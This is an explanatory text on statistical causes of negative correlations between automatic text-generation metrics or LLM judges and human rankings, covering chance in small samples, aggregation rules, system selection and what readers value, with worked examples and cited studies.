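If the scales are right, a negative correlation may still be due to chance. Two unrelated rankings of five systems have a negative tau 41 percent of the time. Even a metric that tends to agree with readers can have a negative tau in a small sample. For example, if the metric's ranking is a noisy copy of the readers' ranking under the Mallows model, with *p* = .4, tau averages .32 but is negative in about one in seven samples of five systems.

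A small change in one score can reverse the sign of a correlation, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) shows. The paper compares three systems on translation involving Hausa, a West African language. People preferred GPT-4o, then Claude, then Gemini. The metric chrF++, which compares short runs of characters and words with a reference translation, gave Claude 40.39, Gemini 38.50 and GPT-4o 38.37. Spearman's rho between these two rankings is −.50, but it would have been +.50 if GPT-4o had scored 0.14 points higher. The paper reports a rho of .5 for its automatic metrics on Hausa, which fits the ranking from BLEU, a metric based on shared words and phrases, but not the ranking from chrF++.

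Leaving out one system at a time shows how much the sign of a correlation depends on each system. Without configuration A, fluency's tau with the human ranking rises from −.40 to 0, and coherence's rises from −.20 to .33. Both negative signs therefore come from this one repetitive configuration, which readers ranked last. Both metrics may still have a real weakness in scoring repetitive text, but the evidence comes from a single system. Adding two or three more repetitive configurations would test this better than rating more texts from the same five.

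### Aspects that pull against each other

A metric can measure its own aspect well and still correlate negatively with an overall human ranking that depends mainly on something else. In the running example, tau with the human ranking is −.40 for fluency, −.20 for coherence and .60 for diversity. Tau between fluency and diversity is also −.40. So if the readers cared mainly about diversity, fluency would probably correlate negatively with their ranking even if none of them disliked fluent text.

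Kendall's partial tau estimates how much of a correlation remains after allowing for a third ranking. For fluency (*f*) and the human ranking (*h*), allowing for diversity (*d*), it is

[*τ*(*f*, *h*) − *τ*(*f*, *d*) × *τ*(*d*, *h*)] / √[(1 − *τ*(*f*, *d*)²) × (1 − *τ*(*d*, *h*)²)]

The result is (−.40 + .24)/.73 = −.22. The same calculation for coherence gives −.10. The conflict with diversity could therefore account for about half of each negative correlation, though five systems are far too few for these figures to be reliable.

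If two qualities are unrelated, their rankings should have a tau near zero, and only a trade-off between the qualities makes it negative. *AD4EDU* (2026), a benchmark of audio descriptions of university lectures for blind and low-vision students, ranked systems by a score for how well they follow accessibility rules. Two versions of this score had system-level correlations of −.40 and −.13 with LLM-AD-Eval, a metric that compares descriptions with reference texts. The paper attributes this to rule-following being a separate dimension that reference-based metrics don't measure. That is plausible, because the intervals for both correlations include zero, but it would explain a correlation near zero rather than a negative one.

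Elgaar and Amiri found an actual trade-off when they had their model control 20 of 40 text properties at a time. Controlling the proportion of unique words made the model worse at hitting targets for length, readability and vocabulary difficulty. They suggest that requiring varied wording makes it harder to write simply or keep to a set length. Systems that score well on one of these properties would then tend to score worse on another.

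The best check is to have people rate each aspect separately and compare each metric with the ratings for its own aspect. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, a coherence metric ordered 27 of 28 pairs of configurations the same way people did when they judged which text made more sense, and it did equally well when they judged which was more human-like. The paper does not claim agreement on the third question, which text was more interesting.

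If only overall ratings are available, the instructions to the raters may explain a low correlation. For *Decoding Decoded* (2024), people ranked 39 continuations of each of three openings. Their rankings had a weak positive correlation with coherence and almost none with diversity. But their instructions were to judge how human-like, fluent and coherent each text was, with no mention of diversity.

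### The aggregation rule

When the ranking under test combines several aspects, the sign can depend on how the evaluator combined them. The running example gives a different result for each of three common rules:

| Rule | Combined order | A's place | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny consensus | A B D C E | 1 | −.20 |
| Rank sum (Borda) | B A D C E | 2 | .00 |
| Raw mean | B D C A E | 4 | .40 |

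All three rules rank the other four configurations in the order B, D, C, E and differ only in where they place A. Readers ranked A last, so each place A drops corrects one pair and adds .20 to tau. The raw mean gets the highest tau because it counts A's low diversity score in full, whereas the Kemeny consensus counts it as a single lost comparison.

The raw mean's tau of .40 comes from one configuration, so it doesn't show that the raw mean is the best rule. An evaluator can check for this cause by repeating the calculation with several rules and, if the sign changes, finding which systems changed rank.

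Gao and colleagues had six models rank one another's answers, and the sign of the correlation also depended on the rule used to combine the rankings. On the general questions, the average tau with Chatbot Arena's order was .36 for the Kemeny consensus but −.24 for instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the model with the fewest first places. On Chinese exam questions, the average was .34 for Kemeny and −.12 for instant-runoff. Both rules combined the same rankings, and each judge's own average tau on the general questions was positive.

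With six judges and six models, several models often have no first places, so the tie-breaking rule determines which is removed first. Breaking ties at random would pull tau towards zero but not below it. A fixed tie-breaking order could make tau negative if it ran opposite to the human ranking, and so could an error in reading the order of removal. When one rule gives a negative tau and all the others give similar positive ones, it makes sense to check the code before the metric.

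The ranking rule can also favor one kind of text. In 2024, Garces Arias and colleagues ranked decoding methods with an extended Bradley-Terry model and with Q\*Text, using the same data on coherence, diversity and perplexity. Where the two rankings differed most, the Bradley-Terry model favored methods with low diversity, such as beam search, while Q\*Text favored highly diverse ones. Readers who dislike repetition would therefore agree more with Q\*Text.

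### Which systems take part

A metric's scores can correlate positively with human ratings within each family of systems and negatively when the families are combined. Suppose three systems in one family get metric scores of 30, 31 and 32 and human ratings of 50, 55 and 60. Three systems in another family get metric scores of 20, 21 and 22 and human ratings of 65, 70 and 75. Tau is 1 within each family, but all nine pairs across families are discordant, so tau for all six systems is (6 − 9)/15 = −.20.

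How well a translation metric correlates with human judgments can depend on the types of system being compared. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, notes that BLEU correlates poorly with human judgments of rule-based systems, and that its correlations rose when researchers left those systems out. In Wei's own analysis of Chinese-to-English translation, BLEU correlated more closely with human judgments for neural systems than for older statistical ones. Wei suggests that if a metric is unreliable across types of system, it should be used only to compare systems of the same type.

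Conversely, a metric can agree with people across all systems but not among the best ones. Such a metric may easily identify bad output but have little ability to rank good output. Outliers can produce the agreement across all systems, and in 2020 Mathur and colleagues advised removing them. Chhun and colleagues followed this advice and left human-written stories out of their correlations, because people rated those stories well above the stories from every system.

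*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) separates these two abilities with a formula:

tau over all captions = *w*(1) × (2 × AUC − 1) + *w*(2) × tau among the acceptable captions

AUC is the probability that the metric scores an acceptable caption above one with the lowest human rating. The weights depend on the mix of captions, not on the metric. With weights of .6 and .4, for example, a metric with an AUC of .95 and a tau of −.20 among acceptable captions would have an overall tau of .46. That would look respectable even though the metric put more pairs of acceptable captions in the wrong order than in the right order.

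*Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) describes a contest in which AI systems made teaching videos for particular learners. An LLM judge scored the videos from 77 teams, and the ten highest-scoring teams went on to a second round, where 59 people compared pairs of videos. The judge's ranking of the strongest systems did not match people's preferences. The paper's explanation is that the judge separated the weak systems clearly but gave the strongest ones nearly identical scores.

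Choosing the ten by the judge's own scores makes a low correlation likely. If *r* is the correlation over all systems and *u* is the spread of the judge's scores after selection divided by their spread before it, then

*r* after selection = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

as long as the relationship is a straight line with even scatter. A judge with an *r* of .80 over the whole field would have only .26 among finalists whose scores were a fifth as spread out. With ten systems, chance alone would then make the observed value negative about a quarter of the time. The human ranking was also uncertain, since 246 comparisons come to only five or six per pair. The mismatch therefore suggests that the judge could not rank the finalists reliably, not that it preferred the worse ones.

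Chhun and colleagues recalculated their correlations for only the best systems, from the top ten down to the top four. For four of the six human criteria, the absolute *r* fell and then rose. They suggest that metrics do better once the remaining systems are few and of similar quality. But these are absolute values, so *r* may have passed through zero and become negative. Chance would also produce a rise, because the absolute *r* for unrelated, normally distributed scores averages .27 with ten systems and .50 with four.

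A smaller set doesn't always lower agreement. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents an automatic way to evaluate reports, repeated its comparison using only the 12 systems that teams had marked as their top priority. Tau changed by only .01 for the full method and rose considerably for simplified versions. The paper suggests that teams had submitted several near-identical systems, which the simplified versions could not tell apart. Clarke and Dietz found lower taus among better systems, but those were also positive.

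Mixing prompts can inflate a correlation, just as mixing systems can. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at *r* = .47 across all responses but only .27 within prompts. The judge correctly picked the best of four responses 31.6 percent of the time, little better than guessing. An evaluator should therefore report separate correlations for each family of systems, for the top of the ranking and within prompts, along with the number of systems in each group.

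### What readers value

If a negative correlation remains after these checks, the metric probably measures something different from what the readers value. Perplexity is an example, because human writing is less predictable than most model output. In Elgaar and Amiri's comparison, human-written reference texts had a perplexity of 35.4, while 11 of the 12 generation methods scored below 22, so a ranking by low perplexity would put human writing near the bottom.

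Whether high or low perplexity should count as better also depends on what perplexity is supposed to measure. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by five language models. Across individual stories, perplexity had weak negative correlations with almost all the ratings, including a rho of −.23 with how effective a story was. People liked predictable stories slightly better, so the negative sign is expected if perplexity is used to measure fluency but wrong if it is used to measure surprise or originality.

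A metric of how much a story's sentences differ in meaning also tended to correlate negatively with the human ratings. Tutone and colleagues suggest that readers dislike variety when nothing connects the ideas, and that a good story needs a balance between variety and a consistent theme. If so, more variety would improve stories from repetitive systems but worsen those from chaotic ones, and the metric could correlate positively with human ratings in one set of systems and negatively in another.

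LLM judges can favor stories that readers don't. Readers in this study found the human and AI stories about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The LLM judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, so its creativity scores could not rank the five models. On average, readers rated the human stories slightly higher for surprise, while the judge rated the AI stories slightly higher. The readers' difference was not significant, so these results don't establish that the judge reversed the readers' order.

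An evaluator can find out what a metric or judge rewards by subtracting the human score from its score and checking which features of the texts correlate with the difference. *BenGER* did this for 45 solutions to legal problems. The judge's mark minus the average human mark correlated at *r* = −.54 with BLEU, which measured overlap with a reference solution. So, contrary to what one might expect, the judge gave less credit than people did for wording close to the reference.

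In the running example, subtracting each configuration's fluency rank from its human rank gives 4, 0, 1, −3 and −2 for A to E. A positive difference means that the configuration ranks higher on fluency than it did with readers. The differences correlate negatively with diversity (*r* = −.81), which means that the fluency metric overrates repetitive configurations, above all A.

Sometimes a negative correlation comes from errors in the human ratings. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, asked people which of two sets of images was more diverse when the correct answer was known. With eight images per set, people were right 26.7 percent of the time when the question didn't name a property such as color or material. Naming the property raised this to 53.3 percent, and having people count the property's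 different values before answering raised it to 77.9 percent. Judging the diversity of a set of texts may be just as hard, so a diversity metric could disagree with people only because the question was too vague.

A second panel of raters can show whether a result depends on who did the rating. In Narayanan's study, an LLM judge agreed with experts but hardly at all with crowdworkers, and the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Someone with only the crowd ratings would have blamed the judge for the disagreement, even though the experts also disagreed with the crowdworkers.

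### Why flipping the sign is risky

A stable negative correlation carries as much information about the order of systems as a positive one of the same size. A correlation is stable here if its sign stays the same for new texts and new systems and its confidence interval excludes zero. If a metric has a tau of −.60 with readers, reversing its order gives the readers' order on 80 percent of pairs. It also helps to know why the correlation is negative. If readers consistently rank systems with higher repetition counts lower, the count is a useful metric, and reversing its scale is harmless.

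Without such a reason, the evaluator may be fitting noise. If two rankings of five systems are unrelated and the evaluator chooses the sign that makes tau positive after seeing the result, tau averages .33 instead of 0. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the sign on one set of systems and testing it on another.

A flipped metric can also fail badly on systems unlike those in the sample. Reversing the fluency ranking in the running example raises tau from −.40 to .40. But when the configuration that produces near-gibberish is added, it ranks first in the reversed ranking, and tau falls to −.07. The reversal worked only because the most fluent of the original five configurations happened to be repetitive, not because anyone prefers disfluent text.

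In Elgaar and Amiri's data, ranking by high perplexity instead of low would improve agreement with the fluency ratings of the four methods that people judged. But applied to all the methods, it would put Mix&Match first, with a perplexity of 165, and Elgaar and Amiri describe that method as sacrificing fluency for control. Tuning a model for high perplexity would do more damage, because random words have very high perplexity.

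When readers seem to prefer a middle value, an evaluator can instead score each system by its distance from human-written text. For the four rated methods, distance from a perplexity of 35.4 has the same tau with fluency (.33) as the flipped metric, but Mix&Match now comes last. Four methods are too few to show that the approach works in general, but it at least doesn't reward the most extreme output.

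### Averaging opposed rankings

When an evaluator can't explain why two rankings conflict, averaging them can hide the conflict. If the rankings are exact opposites, every system gets the same rank sum, so the systems look equally good even though the two rankings disagree about every pair.

Partial conflicts are harder to notice because the average still produces an order. In the running example, the fluency and diversity ranks add up to 3 for B, 6 for A, and 7 each for C, D and E. A comes second although it is last on diversity. C ranks third on one aspect and fourth on the other, so its total is only one higher than A's. Yet A suits someone who needs fluent text and doesn't mind repetition, while C suits hardly anyone because B beats it on both aspects.

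Averaging the correlations also hides the conflict. The taus of fluency, coherence and diversity with the human ranking average 0, which makes the metrics look unrelated to readers' judgments, even though the separate values suggest that these readers disliked repetition.

It is therefore better to publish opposed rankings side by side, or to keep only the comparisons that both support. The fluency and diversity rankings agree on three pairs, placing B above C, D and E, and leave A unranked against all the others. Generalised stochastic dominance, which Garces Arias and colleagues used to compare human text with five decoding strategies, applies the same principle to scores and ratings.
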